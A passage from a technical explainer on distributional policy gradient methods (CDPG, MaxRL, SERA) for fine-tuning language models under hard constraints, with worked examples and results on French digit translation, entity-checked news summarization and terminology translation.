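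| Output x | a(x\|c) | π(x\|c) | Weight | π × weight | π × (weight − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Les deux sœurs sont parties | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Les 2 sœurs sont parties | 0.06 | 0.45 | 1.33 | 0.60 | +0.15 |
| Les 2 sœurs s'en sont allées | 0.04 | 0.05 | 8.00 | 0.40 | +0.35 |

The policy writes one passing translation nine times as often as the other, but CDPG reinforces them in proportion to their target probabilities, 0.60 and 0.40. This holds for any policy because π(x|c) cancels, so the average update is the same as it would be with samples from p_c.

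The last column shows the effect of subtracting 1 from each weight in the gradient, as Kruszewski and colleagues do. This is the earlier trick of subtracting Z, which becomes 1 for every prompt once the weights are divided by Z_c. A failing translation now has a weight of −1, so sampling it lowers its probability directly. Without the subtraction, failing outputs lose probability only when passing ones gain it. The entries in the column equal p_c(x) − π(x|c), so they all reach zero when the policy matches the target.

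The weight resembles a reward, and Korbak and colleagues call it a pseudoreward. In their companion paper on reinforcement learning and distribution matching, they warn that training does not maximize the average weight over the policy's outputs. That average is 1 for every policy that covers the target, so training cannot increase it. An output's weight falls as the policy produces it more often.

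### Sampling from the base model instead

Importance sampling works with any source of samples that can produce every output in the target. If the samples come from the base model, a(x|c) replaces π(x|c) in the denominator of the weight and cancels the a(x|c) in P_c(x). This leaves

−∇CE(p_c, π(·|c)) = (1/Z_c) · average over x from a(·|c) of [ b(x,c) · ∇log π(x|c) ].

Failing outputs have zero weight, and all passing outputs of a prompt have the same weight. The resulting method samples from the base model, discards the failures and trains on the rest as ordinary supervised data. This common method is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and Kruszewski and colleagues derive it this way in an appendix. It does not need the value of a(x|c), because samples from the base model already occur in the right proportions.

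The last line of the derivation drops 1/Z_c as a constant of proportionality. This is harmless with one prompt, but with many it can bring back the imbalance. Of 100 sampled translations for each of the two example prompts, about 10 pass for the sisters and 60 for the page reference. Training on all 70 with equal weight minimizes L_const. To minimize L, one can average the loss over each prompt's passing outputs separately, or keep sampling until every prompt has the same number of passing outputs.

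Davis and Recht analyze both remedies for samples drawn from the current policy. The first gives the log V objective approximately, and the second gives it exactly. Switching to samples from the current policy therefore changes what the model learns, unless the weights include a(x|c)/π(x|c). This affects rejection-sampling fine-tuning that runs in several rounds and samples from the latest model each time. If the first round fits p_c perfectly, later rounds change nothing. If it makes one passing translation too common, that excess becomes part of the next round's target, whereas CDPG would correct it.

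Kruszewski and colleagues point to two practical advantages of sampling from the policy. The first is efficiency. The base model produces a passing translation of the sisters' sentence once in ten tries throughout training, while a policy that has learned to pass half the time needs only two tries. The second is a lower risk of overfitting. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning usually works from a fixed pool of outputs, which a model can memorize, as GPT-2 did in the earlier test with "amazing". CDPG generates new outputs in every round. It reuses its 5,000 prompts, so it could still overfit to those, and Korbak and colleagues measured results on a separate set of 5,000.

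Kim and colleagues compared DPG with supervised training on filtered samples, using equal numbers of generated samples. In one task, the language model Gemma-2B had to write a 30-token text containing "amazing". It did so about once in 435 tries, so 800,000 samples yield only about 1,840 training texts. In the other task, which did use prompts, GPT-2 had to continue five negative story openings so that the last sentence was highly positive. It succeeded 0.5% of the time, so 1.5 million samples yield about 7,500 stories. In both tasks, the supervised method eventually stopped improving, while DPG kept improving and ended with a lower forward KL.

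The shortage of training examples seems the likelier cause of the plateau. Kim and colleagues attribute it partly to the growing mismatch between the policy and the base model that supplies the samples. That explanation is doubtful, because base-model outputs that pass the filter are exact samples from the target, no matter how far the policy has moved.

DPG has the same shortage at the start, when its policy is still the base model. To fix this, Kim and colleagues added an instruction such as "Next sentence should contain 'amazing'" to the prompt, fine-tuned the policy on the outputs that passed, and then began DPG training. The instructed model tended to put the word nearer the beginning of the text than the target does. Training on the instructed samples alone would have kept this skew, but DPG can correct it because it weights samples by comparing the policy with the uninstructed base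 model. With this warm start, the pass rate rose from 0.23% to 41.6% in the first task and from 0.5% to 30.6% in the second.

Sampling from the policy helps most when pass rates are very low, as they were in both tasks. In the Python task, by contrast, about 40% of the base model's functions compiled, so even a perfect policy would produce only two and a half times as many usable samples. The simpler method loses much less in that case, and its samples also have the advantage of equal weights within each prompt.

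## Estimating each prompt's partition function from samples

The exact Z_c is a sum over too many outputs to list, so Korbak and colleagues estimate it from the outputs they already sample in each round of training. When outputs rarely satisfy the constraint, the estimate is inaccurate enough to change what the model learns.

### An average of importance ratios

For M outputs x_1, …, x_M sampled from the policy for prompt c, the estimate is

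Ẑ_c = (1/M) Σ P_c(x_j)/π(x_j|c), summing over the M samples.

The estimate of Z_c is unbiased. The policy samples output x with probability π(x|c), and x contributes P_c(x)/π(x|c), so π(x|c) cancels in the expectation, leaving the sum of P_c(x) over all outputs, which is Z_c. This holds for any number of samples M, even M = 1, as long as the policy can produce every output with P_c(x) > 0.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the policy. As a fraction of Z_c, its standard deviation is

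√( [Σ p_c(x)²/π(x|c) − 1] / M ), summing over all outputs x.

On the first step, the policy equals the base model, so every passing output has a ratio of 1 and Ẑ_c is the share of samples that pass. With 32 samples, the standard deviation of Ẑ_c is 53% of Z_c for the sentence about the sisters (Z_c = 0.10) and 14% for the page reference (Z_c = 0.60). For the half-trained policy described earlier, which passes half the time but nearly always with "Les 2 sœurs sont parties", the standard deviation for the sentence about the sisters is 31% of Z_c. If a policy matched its target exactly, every output would have the same ratio, Z_c, and one sample would be enough to estimate Z_c exactly.

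Training can also make the estimate worse. Suppose the policy always passes but writes "Les 2 sœurs s'en sont allées" only once in a thousand tries. Most batches of 32 contain only the other translation and give an estimate of 0.06. About 3% of batches include the rare translation, whose ratio of 40 raises the estimate to about 1.3. The estimates still average 0.10, but no batch gives that value.

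### Dividing by the estimate

The reciprocal of an unbiased estimate of Z_c is a biased estimate of 1/Z_c. Suppose Z_c is 0.10, and the estimate Ẑ_c is 0.05 half the time and 0.15 the other half. Ẑ_c averages 0.10, but its reciprocals are 20 and 6.7, which average 13.3 instead of 10.

In CDPG the ratios and the estimate come from the same samples, so their errors are linked. A batch with few successes has a low Ẑ_c, which raises the weight of each success in it. The M weights for a prompt sum to M, so a lone success gets a weight of M, whatever its probability ratio. With the exact Z_c, the half-trained policy's two passing translations have weights of 1.33 and 8. If either one is the only success in a batch of 32, its weight is 32.

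This weakens the correction toward the base model's proportions, which depends on differences in weight between passing outputs in the same batch. A lone success has no other success to differ from. For the half-trained policy, the rarer translation should receive 40% of the reinforcement. With an estimated constant it receives less on average:

| Samples per prompt (M) | Average share for "Les 2 sœurs s'en sont allées" |
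|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 32 | 35% |
| Exact Z_c | 40% |

At M = 1, every success has a weight of 1 and every failure a weight of 0, so the update is REINFORCE. A larger M moves the update toward exact CDPG, and the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/M.

CDPG discards each estimate after one round, although Z_c never changes. Since a prompt comes up about six times in a run, pooling its estimates would eventually average about 200 ratios instead of 32. Pooling would also reduce how much a lone successful sample influences its own weight.

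### When every sample fails

A prompt contributes no gradient if all M of its outputs fail, which happens with probability (1 − V)^M when the pass rate is V. In the translation task, the base model's average pass rate was 0.006. At that rate, with 32 samples per prompt, about 82% of the prompts in the first round would contribute nothing, leaving five or six useful prompts out of 32. In the Python task, with a pass rate of about 0.4 and 64 samples per prompt, the probability that all outputs fail is less than one in a hundred trillion.

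These calculations assume that every prompt has the average pass rate. If 2% of the sentences passed 30% of the time and the rest never did, the average would still be 0.006, but 98% of prompts would contribute nothing. Any spread in pass rates raises the share of prompts with no passing samples, so 82% is the lowest value consistent with an average of 0.006. The Python figure could also be far too optimistic, because some function signatures may almost never lead to code that compiles. The 0.006 average is only a rough guide to pass rates during training, because Korbak and colleagues evaluated translations with beam search but trained on ordinary samples, which vary more.

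Empty prompts bring back part of the imbalance that dividing by Z_c should remove. On the first step all successes for a prompt have equal weight, so whenever there is at least one, the update is correct on average. Otherwise it is zero. The expected update is therefore the correct gradient multiplied by the probability of at least one success:

| Pass rate | M = 1 | M = 4 | M = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
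| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.175 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.032 |

With 32 samples, the page reference and the sisters get almost equal weight. But a prompt whose samples pass six times in a thousand still gets 5.6 times the weight of one whose samples pass once in a thousand, which is nearly the six-to-one ratio of their pass rates. Estimating Z_c evens out the weights of prompts only if their pass rates are not much below 1/M.

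The problem eases as the policy improves. With 32 samples per prompt, 19% of prompts have no success at a pass rate of 5%, but only 3% have none at a pass rate of 10%. Successes on easier sentences can also raise the pass rate on harder ones.

A warm start can reduce the number of problems on which every attempt fails. In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to write programs that the verification tool Verus could check. Before the main reinforcement learning began, repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own verified outputs raised the pass rate from 0.4% to 26.6%. With eight attempts per problem, that would cut the share of problems without a success from 97% to 8%. Yang also tried giving partial credit for features such as complete code blocks and required clauses. Final performance repeatedly got worse, though these were exploratory runs without proper controls.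 In CDPG, partial credit would have the further drawback of changing the target distribution.

Prompts with no successful samples also distort the measurement of progress. Korbak and colleagues use the same kind of estimate to compute the forward KL from each target. In their formula, a prompt with no successes adds zero divergence, while a prompt with one success adds log M, the largest possible value. At a pass rate of 0.006, the base model's true divergence is 5.1 nats, but an estimate from 32 samples would average about 0.6. The measured divergence could rise early in training because more prompts start to produce successes.

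### The small constant in the denominator

The constant ε prevents division by zero when every sample fails, but it also multiplies the weights in all other batches by Ẑ_c/(Ẑ_c + ε).

This barely matters on the first step. With 32 samples, the smallest nonzero estimate is 1/32, so an ε of, say, 0.0001 reduces the weights by at most 0.3%. Later the estimate can be much smaller. If the base model passes once in a million tries on some prompt and the policy has learned to pass regularly, the ratios are around one in a million, and the same ε cuts the weights to about 1% of their proper size. When Z_c is well below ε, the denominator is nearly constant, so such prompts count in proportion to Z_c, as they would if all prompts shared a single constant.

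Kruszewski and colleagues instead replace any estimate below 0.0001 with 0.0001. This leaves larger estimates unchanged, but prompts whose estimates fall below this floor have the same problem.

### Four samples or 128

Kruszewski and colleagues tested whether a better estimate of Z_c would help in their theorem-proving experiments. Each training step used four sampled proofs for each of 128 problems. They compared estimating Z_c from those four proofs with using a constant computed beforehand from 128 base-model samples per problem. They found no clear advantage for the precomputed constant and kept the four-sample estimate.

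Compute was a good reason for that choice. Sampling 128 proofs for each of about 9,800 training problems requires about 1.25 million proofs, while a whole training run used 102,400.

The result is a little surprising, given how much accuracy is lost with four samples in the sisters example. The rough estimate may help by limiting the noise. If four weights sum to 4, none can exceed 4, while a weight based on an accurate Z_c can be much larger. The four-sample version has more bias and the 128-sample version has more variance, and these errors may roughly offset each other. Another possible explanation is that the problems were fairly easy. The base model proved 55% of the test problems on an average attempt, and at that rate four attempts all fail only 4% of the time. The comparison therefore gives little guidance for a task like the translation one, where successes are rare.

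### Averaging over the successes only

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes MaxRL, which handles batches in nearly the same way without estimating Z_c. It samples N outputs for a prompt, counts the K that pass, and averages ∇log π(x|c) over those K. If K is zero, the prompt contributes nothing. REINFORCE sums the same gradients but divides by N.

The average over successes estimates ∇log V, the maximum likelihood gradient. Differentiating the policy's pass rate, V = Σ π(x|c) b(x,c), gives

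∇V = average over x from π(·|c) of [ b(x,c) · ∇log π(x|c) ].

Dividing by V turns this into an average over passing outputs only.

On the first step, CDPG's match with maximum likelihood extends to MaxRL, where it holds in every batch, not just on average. Each of the K passing outputs then has a ratio of 1, so CDPG gives it a weight of M/K. Averaging over the M samples makes this 1/K, the same weight as in MaxRL (ignoring ε).

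After that they separate, because CDPG's target is the filtered base model and MaxRL's is the filtered current policy. For the half-trained policy, the two methods aim at these distributions:

| Output x | π(x\|c) | CDPG's target | MaxRL's current target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Les deux sœurs sont parties | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Les 2 sœurs sont parties | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Les 2 sœurs s'en sont allées | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

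MaxRL takes the policy's nine-to-one preference as given and only removes the failures, whereas CDPG pulls the two translations back toward three to two.

### What a finite number of samples optimizes

The MaxRL paper proves exactly which objective its update follows when N is finite. The logarithm of the pass rate has the expansion

log V = −Σ (1 − V)^k / k, summing over k = 1, 2, 3, …

and N samples optimize the first N terms:

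J_N = −Σ (1 − V)^k / k, summing over k = 1, …, N.

The proof extends the earlier argument about empty prompts. MaxRL always gives successes equal weight, so at every step, not only the first, the expected update is

[1 − (1 − V)^N] · ∇log V = [1 − (1 − V)^N]/V · ∇V.

The fraction equals 1 + (1 − V) + … + (1 − V)^(N−1). Multiplying its terms by ∇V gives the gradients of the N terms of J_N.

(1 − V)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail, so the kth term of J_N rewards at least one success in k attempts, for k from 1 to N. At N = 1, maximizing J_N means maximizing the pass rate, as REINFORCE does. As N grows, J_N approaches log V. Extra samples therefore change MaxRL's objective, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

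The version used in practice also subtracts the average gradient of all N samples to reduce noise, and it skips batches without a success. The subtracted average has an expected value of zero over all batches, but not over those that remain after skipping. This removes one term from the objective, so the practical version optimizes J_(N−1) instead of J_N. The change matters little at N = 16, but at N = 2 it reduces the method to REINFORCE.

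### How well it works

The paper first tested MaxRL on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, where the exact gradient of log V is available for comparison. A randomly initialized classifier is right about once in a thousand tries. REINFORCE made no real progress from that starting point, while MaxRL with at least 1,024 samples per image performed about as well as exact maximum likelihood.

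Other experiments measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model with three million parameters learned to solve mazes, and a language model with 360 million learned GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The comparisons included GRPO and PKPO, a method that here optimized pass@16 directly:

| Task and measure | GRPO | PKPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, pass@1 | 39.6% | 74.5% | 84.4% |
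| Mazes, pass@256 | 43.0% | 77.9% | 94.3% |
| GSM8K, pass@1 | 29.3% | 30.7% | 33.2% |
| GSM8K, pass@1024 | 48.8% | 75.9% | 83.4% |

MaxRL also beat PKPO at pass@16, which PKPO optimizes. On models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks and improved on the base model's pass@k in seven of eight comparisons. Some differences were small. For example, with majority voting over 4,096 attempts, the larger model scored 26.7% on AIME 2025 when trained with MaxRL and 23.3% with GRPO, a difference of one question out of 30.

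These runs improved coverage without a penalty for moving away from the base model, which suggests that GRPO loses much of its coverage by neglecting hard prompts. But pass@k only measures whether at least one attempt succeeds. A model could solve every problem in just one way and still get a perfect score, so the results do not show that MaxRL preserves the base model's distribution, as CDPG aims to do.

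Yang used the same weighting in *ANCORA* and saw no large or consistent difference from GRPO's weighting in early runs. Those runs were not a controlled comparison either, but they are a reason to doubt that the advantage is equally large everywhere.

### Giving hard prompts more samples

With a fixed N, MaxRL still shrinks the gradients of hard prompts more than those of easy ones, because the practical version multiplies ∇log V by 1 − (1 − V)^(N−1). Dividing by this factor would correct this imbalance on average, but just as many prompts would have no successful samples, and the gradients of the rest would be noisier.

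*SERA* keeps the total number of samples fixed and moves some of them from easy prompts to hard ones. To give every prompt the same factor, a prompt with pass rate V should get

N = 1 + C / (−log(1 − V))

samples, where C is a number chosen to use up the budget. Suppose the sisters and the page reference share 32 samples, and the policy still passes 10% and 60% of the time. With 16 samples each, their factors are 0.79 and 1.00. Giving 28 samples to the sisters and 4 to the page reference makes both factors about 0.94.

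The pass rates are unknown, so SERA estimates them from earlier training epochs. It also reweights the outputs so that prompts with more samples do not get more weight. Under this formula, a prompt that never passes would take up almost the whole sampling budget, so SERA limits the samples per prompt and can skip prompts unlikely to produce both successes and failures. The balance therefore holds only among the remaining prompts.

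On ImageNet, with exact pass rates and an average of 128 samples per image, the cosine similarity between the sampled gradient and the exact one rose from 0.43 under MaxRL to 0.63 (1 would mean the same direction). With estimated pass rates, SERA raised pass@256 on a revised GSM8K test set by 5.1 percentage points over MaxRL with the same number of training samples. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it raised pass@512 on BeyondAIME, a set of competition-level problems, by 8 points. The same allocation should help CDPG early in training, while its updates are still close to MaxRL's.

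*RL2ML* questions whether prompts should have equal weight. It multiplies ∇V by V^(−γ), so that γ = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning, γ = 1 gives maximum likelihood, and larger values give hard prompts even more weight. As in MaxRL, the update for each N is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a finite-sample objective. The update is the average gradient of the successes, multiplied by a scale that depends on the number of successes. For one success in 32 samples, the scale is 1/32 at γ = 0, 1 at γ = 1 and 16.5 at γ = 2.

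Large scales are risky because, when only one output succeeds, the average over successes is that single output's gradient. The variance caused by which outputs happen to pass is proportional to the squared scale divided by the number of successes. With one success, moving from γ = 1 to γ = 2 multiplies that variance by about 270. *RL2ML* concludes that the best γ depends on the evaluation metric, on how readily each prompt's pass rate responds to training, and on the noise. It supports this with derivations and a stylized example, which are a reason to tune γ but not evidence for a particular value. CDPG has the same noise problem as MaxRL at γ = 1, since one lucky success in 32 samples produces an update with the same total weight as 20 successes.

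## Results on translation and summarization

Korbak and colleagues tested CDPG on a translation task that the base model almost always failed, and on a summarization task where pass rates varied a lot between articles. Very low pass rates and uneven ones both make the constant Z_c hard to handle. Their 2021 workshop paper, *Controlling Conditional Language Models with Distributional Policy Gradients*, already included summarization, and they added translation in the full version a year later.

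### A shared protocol

Both experiments start from T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters that Google released in 2019. Its training had already included English–French translation and news summarization, so it could do both tasks before any fine-tuning.

Every method was trained on the same 5,000 prompts for 1,000 rounds, which took about a million calls to the checker. Human-written translations and summaries were used only to score outputs on the 5,000 held-out prompts.

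Korbak and colleagues compared CDPG with the version that divides every weight by a single constant Z, and with REINFORCE, using the test result b(x,c) as the reward. They also ran the KL-penalized reinforcement learning method that Ziegler and colleagues developed in 2019 for training on human preferences. The penalty's weight β started at 0.2 and was adjusted automatically during training to steer the divergence from the base model toward 6 nats.

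For every run they tracked two divergences, averaged over prompts. KL(p_c‖π) measures how far the policy still is from its targets, and KL(π‖a) measures how far it has moved from the base model. A small KL(π‖a) is not good in itself, since a policy that had learned nothing would be at zero, while one that matched its target for the sentence about the sisters would be 2.30 nats from the base model.

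The distance to a target has two sources. Let V be the policy's pass rate on a prompt, and let π⁺ be the policy's distribution over passing outputs only. For a passing output, π(x|c) = V·π⁺(x|c), so

KL(p_c‖π) = log(1/V) + KL(p_c‖π⁺).

The first term comes from failing outputs and the second from wrong proportions among the passing ones. The half-trained policy passes half the time, nearly always with the same translation, so its terms are 0.69 and 0.31 nats. REINFORCE optimizes only the first term, so the second can grow during training.

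### Digits in French translations

The English sentences came from Europarl, a corpus of European Parliament debates, and each contained a number word that had to be translated into French as a digit. Korbak and colleagues call this a toy case of terminology control, where a translator must use prescribed words for certain terms.

T5-small passed the test at a rate of 0.006, since it nearly always writes "deux" for "two". CDPG raised the rate to 0.7 with almost no drop in BLEU. Some drop is unavoidable because the human reference translations also spell out numbers. A 25-word translation that matched its reference except for a digit in place of one spelled-out number in the middle would score 89 out of 100.

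The constant-Z version stayed much further from the targets than CDPG. The KL-penalized method barely improved on the base model's pass rate. REINFORCE did raise the pass rate, but its BLEU score collapsed. Korbak and colleagues print the translations of five randomly chosen test sentences, and the verdicts fit this picture:

| Method | Translations that passed, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0 |
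| KL-penalized | 0 |
| Constant Z | 1 |
| CDPG | 4 |
| REINFORCE | 5 |

One of the five sentences mentions "the first two decisions of Parliament". The base model wrote "des deux premières décisions" and CDPG wrote "des 2 premières décisions". CDPG's only other change was to replace "non affiliés" with "non inscrits", the European Parliament's own term for members outside any political group. REINFORCE's version begins "La position des 222-2, (DE), 223221225552; 1112, 5511, 622422655" and continues in digits to the end. According to Korbak and colleagues, REINFORCE learned to append all the digits after each translation, but in the printed samples the French breaks off after a few words and digits replace the rest of the translation.

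Some of CDPG's successes are awkward French. Another sentence concerns two nuclear power plants, "one planned in Morocco and one in Turkey", which CDPG translated as "1 planifiée au Maroc, 1 en Turquie". A French writer would spell out the numbers. CDPG's version is still more accurate than the base model's, which merged the two plants into one "prévue au Maroc en Turquie". CDPG's only failure was the sentence about a thorny question, in which "one" is a pronoun. Its translation was correct but contained no digit, so it failed the lookup-table check. REINFORCE passed by inserting a "1" and then a long string of other digits.

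### Why the digit strings pass, and why CDPG avoids them

The checker accepts the right digit anywhere in the translation, so an output with all nine digits always passes, regardless of the source. REINFORCE probably led the model to such outputs gradually, because a translation with a stray digit is slightly more likely to pass than one without, and the reward doesn't depend on how the digit got there.

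In CDPG the weight of an output depends on how likely the base model is to write it. Suppose the base model would add all nine digits after its translation of the sisters' sentence once in a billion tries. With Z_c = 0.10, the target probability of that output is one in a hundred million. If the policy wrote it half the time, its weight would be 0.00000002, while REINFORCE would give it a weight of 1.

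That calculation uses the exact Z_c. The protection is weaker when Z_c is estimated from the batch, because a batch whose only successes are digit strings has a tiny Ẑ_c, and dividing by it would restore their weights to normal size. A small constant ε, such as 0.0001, keeps those weights near zero. It also underweights very hard prompts, but it prevents CDPG from reinforcing outputs that the base model would almost never write.

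A KL penalty should rule out digit strings too. For the same output, the log ratio between policy and base model is about 20 nats, which at β = 0.2 subtracts 4 points of reward, while passing adds only 1. The penalty should still have allowed honest successes. On a sentence with a pass rate of 0.006, the best policy for β = 0.2 passes 47% of the time. Matching the target fully takes a divergence of 5.1 nats, and the schedule was set to reach 6. Since the objective allowed the solution, the KL-penalized run more likely failed because the optimizer never began to make progress, perhaps because successes were so rare at the start. This baseline is weak evidence about KL penalties in general, since a different schedule or a warm start might have changed the result.

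CDPG cut the measured distance to the targets almost by half, a smaller improvement than the jump in pass rate might suggest. If every prompt had a pass rate of 0.7, failing outputs would contribute only 0.36 nats. The true starting distance was at least 5.1 nats if sampled translations passed as rarely as the evaluated ones, so halving it would leave more than 2 nats that failures at that rate don't account for. This remainder could come from wrong proportions among passing translations, or from a group of sentences that the model still almost never gets right. But estimates from 32 samples per prompt badly understate the distance when most prompts have no passing sample, so the measured starting distance was probably far too low and the true improvement larger.

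### Summaries with the right names

Korbak and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues, who found hallucinated content in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries that models wrote. Most of this content had no basis in the article, and the rest was a garbled version of something in it. An invented name is a clear case of content with no basis, and a program can easily catch it.

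The articles came from CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news stories with short reference summaries. A summary passes the test if it names at least four entities and all of them appear in the article. Without the minimum, a summary with no named entities would pass. Korbak and colleagues adapted the test from Nan and colleagues (2021). It uses spaCy, a small off-the-shelf program, to find the names of people, organizations, places, buildings, events, and national, religious or political groups. It ignores dates, times and numbers because writers express them in so many ways.

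Two of the evaluation metrics also count entities. Let E(·) be the set of entities in a text and t the reference summary. Then

precision = |E(x) ∩ E(c)| / |E(x)|

recall = |E(x) ∩ E(t)| / |E(t)|.

Precision is the share of the summary's entities that occur in the article, so a low value means many of the names are invented. Recall is the share of the reference's entities that the summary also mentions, a rough measure of whether it picked the important ones. For example, if a summary names five entities, of which four occur in the article and three are among the six in the reference, its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%. This summary fails the constraint because one of its entities is not in the article.

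ROUGE-L measures overlap with the reference summary by the longest series of words that the two texts share in the same order. Distinct-2 measures repetition of word pairs within a single summary. To compare variety across summaries, Korbak and colleagues also counted how often each token occurred in 10,280 samples from each model, since a model with a narrower vocabulary uses fewer rare tokens.

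They plot these results over time and describe them in words:

| Method | Distance to target | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L | Rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDPG | Falls steadily | Rises | Rises | Rises | About as many as the base model |
| Constant Z | Falls, then grows again after about 500 rounds | Worse than CDPG | Worse than CDPG | Worse than CDPG | About as many as the base model |
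| KL-penalized | No steady fall | Little change | Little change | Little change | Fewer |
| REINFORCE | No steady fall | No increase | Rises | Falls | Fewer |

CDPG also raised Distinct-2 and increased the frequency of every kind of entity, including rare ones. The constant-Z version came closest to CDPG but was much less stable. Researchers later reran this task with divergences other than the forward KL.

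The KL-penalized model hardly changed from the base model. For four of the articles in the appendix, the two models' summaries are identical. REINFORCE changed the model much more, but for the worse. Its summaries mention a large number of entities, which raises recall almost automatically, but many are irrelevant and some are invented. In the printed examples it mostly copies name-filled sentences from the top of the article until the summary breaks off. In one of them it miscopied the name of the footballer Steven Pienaar, who also appears as "Pienanar" and "Pienar", and the summary failed the test.

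Copying makes more sense as a strategy than writing digits, and for two of the other articles it produced summaries that passed. A news article's opening sentences usually contain many names, and all of those names are necessarily in the article. The constraint does not distinguish a good summary from a copied introduction, and ROUGE-L only partly does.

### Why ROUGE went up

The higher ROUGE scores are surprising because CDPG never used the reference summaries. Korbak and colleagues suggest that T5-small was biased toward mentioning too few correct entities, judged by the references, and that meeting the constraint reduced this bias. The examples support this. For the article about Pienaar's injuries, the base model's summary began with "the 33-year-old midfielder", while CDPG's began with his name. For an article about the former footballer Franz Beckenbauer, the base model wrote only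 "german legend", while CDPG also identified him.

Length may also be part of the explanation. CDPG's summary is longer than the base model's for all four of these articles, and a longer summary has more chances to share words with the reference. One of CDPG's summaries is too long and stops mid-sentence. Summaries with at least four names tend to be longer than summaries with two, so the target distribution favors length. Comparing summaries of equal length would separate the two explanations. REINFORCE's drop in ROUGE shows that more names and more text do not raise ROUGE on their own.

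Two of CDPG's summaries in these examples still failed the test. One, about a family raising money for a kidney transplant, added the mother's name to the base model's version but had fewer than four entities.

### True names in false statements

The entity test checks which entities a summary names but not what the summary claims about them. Beckenbauer's remarks followed Bayern Munich's 3–1 loss to Porto, but the base model's summary of the article states that "porto lost 3-1 to porto". The test rejected that summary for other reasons, since it cannot detect this error. A summary reporting that Porto lost 3–1 to Bayern Munich, according to Franz Beckenbauer in New York, would pass despite reversing the result, because it names four entities that are all in the article. A wrong score would also pass, because numbers don't count as entities.

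CDPG made a mistake of this kind in its summary of the kidney transplant story. The patient, Justin, has a son named Sammy, and Laney Griner is Justin's wife and Sammy's mother. Right after mentioning Justin, the summary calls her "his wife and mother", which makes her sound like Justin's mother. The base model made the same mistake without naming her.

The target distribution preserves such errors. If a fifth of the base model's passing summaries get a relationship wrong, so do a fifth of the target's, and a policy that matched the target perfectly would make these errors at the same rate. Requiring more names might make them more common, since each additional person in a summary gives the model another chance to misstate who did what.

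The test also rejects some accurate summaries. It compares names as text, so it can treat "US" as invented if the article uses "United States". An article about one person in one town may have no natural summary with four entities. In these cases CDPG pushes the model away from good summaries, although the base model's influence limits how strange the alternatives are.

These results date from 2021 and 2022 and come from a very small model. They are good evidence that CDPG can teach a hard constraint without badly damaging the model, and that REINFORCE with the same checker can badly damage it. They cannot show how much either effect would matter in a current system, which would produce far better translations and summaries before this training.

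### Terminology translation in 2026

Translation researchers still compete on the full version of the digit task, which is translating with required terms. WMT (2026), the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, held its fourth terminology competition this year, after those in 2021, 2023 and 2025. In the main track, systems translated documents of about 2,000 words from English to Polish and from Spanish to Basque, using a dictionary of required terms for the whole collection. In another track, systems received sample translations instead of a dictionary and had to work out the terms from them.

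The organizers write that systems are nearly perfect on single sentences but still need much improvement on whole documents, and that it is hard to combine accurate terms with good translation overall. They therefore score both and look for systems that no competitor beats on both measures at once. Each system must also translate without a dictionary and with a dictionary of random words from the text, so that the organizers can separate the effect of real terminology from that of extra hints in general.

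Liao and Melero (2026), in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, give the official scores of the eight submissions, out of 22, that got the most terms right. These are some of them, averaged over the two language pairs. The measure of quality is chrF++, which compares short stretches of characters and words with a human translation:

| System | Terms correct | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
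| Human reference | 96.4% | 100 |
| Agentic-OPUS | 95.7% | 75.3 |
| HW-TSC | 95.3% | 73.8 |
| Cozy | 95.0% | 75.6 |
| SalamandraTA | 94.2% | 74.6 |

The best systems score within a point of the human translators on term accuracy. For Polish, five of the eight systems scored higher than the human reference, which got 93.6% of terms right. This doesn't make them better translators, because professionals sometimes depart from the dictionary and a dictionary-based score counts that as an error.

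The basic test has changed little since the digit experiment. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation model from the AI company Cohere, counts a success when a source term appears in the input and its prescribed translation appears in the output. A model trained on that score alone could score well by listing the dictionary's translations, much as REINFORCE listed digits. To guard against this, the WMT organizers separately measure overall quality, whether terms fit the grammar around them, and whether a system translates each term the same way throughout.

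### The methods that translators use now

Early systems forced the required terms into the output during generation, which was slow and produced stilted sentences. Dinu and colleagues showed in 2019 that a model could instead learn to copy the required translations from the source text, where they had been written in. Large language models made this much easier, because the dictionary can go in the prompt.

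Some teams have since used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct terms. *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025) reports that GRPO made models with about four billion parameters follow the dictionary more closely. Translation quality, as measured by the learned metric COMET, dropped moderately, and more for Qwen3 than for Gemma 3. The drop was much milder than with REINFORCE and T5-small. Before this training, the models got about 40–55% of real terms right but 77–96% of random words, because random words are mostly common ones that a model would translate as the dictionary prescribes anyway.

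Liao and Melero, at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, built their 2026 system around the observation that an example teaches a model nothing about following a dictionary if the model would have used the prescribed term anyway. They had an earlier version of their 7-billion-parameter model translate each candidate sentence without a dictionary, and kept only the sentences where it missed at least one prescribed term. These sentences, which they call hard examples, made up 52.5% of the pool.

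To test the idea, they trained the same model on mixtures with different shares of hard examples, always 76,000 in total, and measured the share of correct terms on the 2025 test set:

| Hard examples in the mixture | Terms correct |
|---|---|
| 0% | 78.7% |
| 25% | 86.7% |
| 50% | 86.3% |
| 75% | 89.2% |
| 100% | 89.9% |
| Random sample of the pool | 88.5% |

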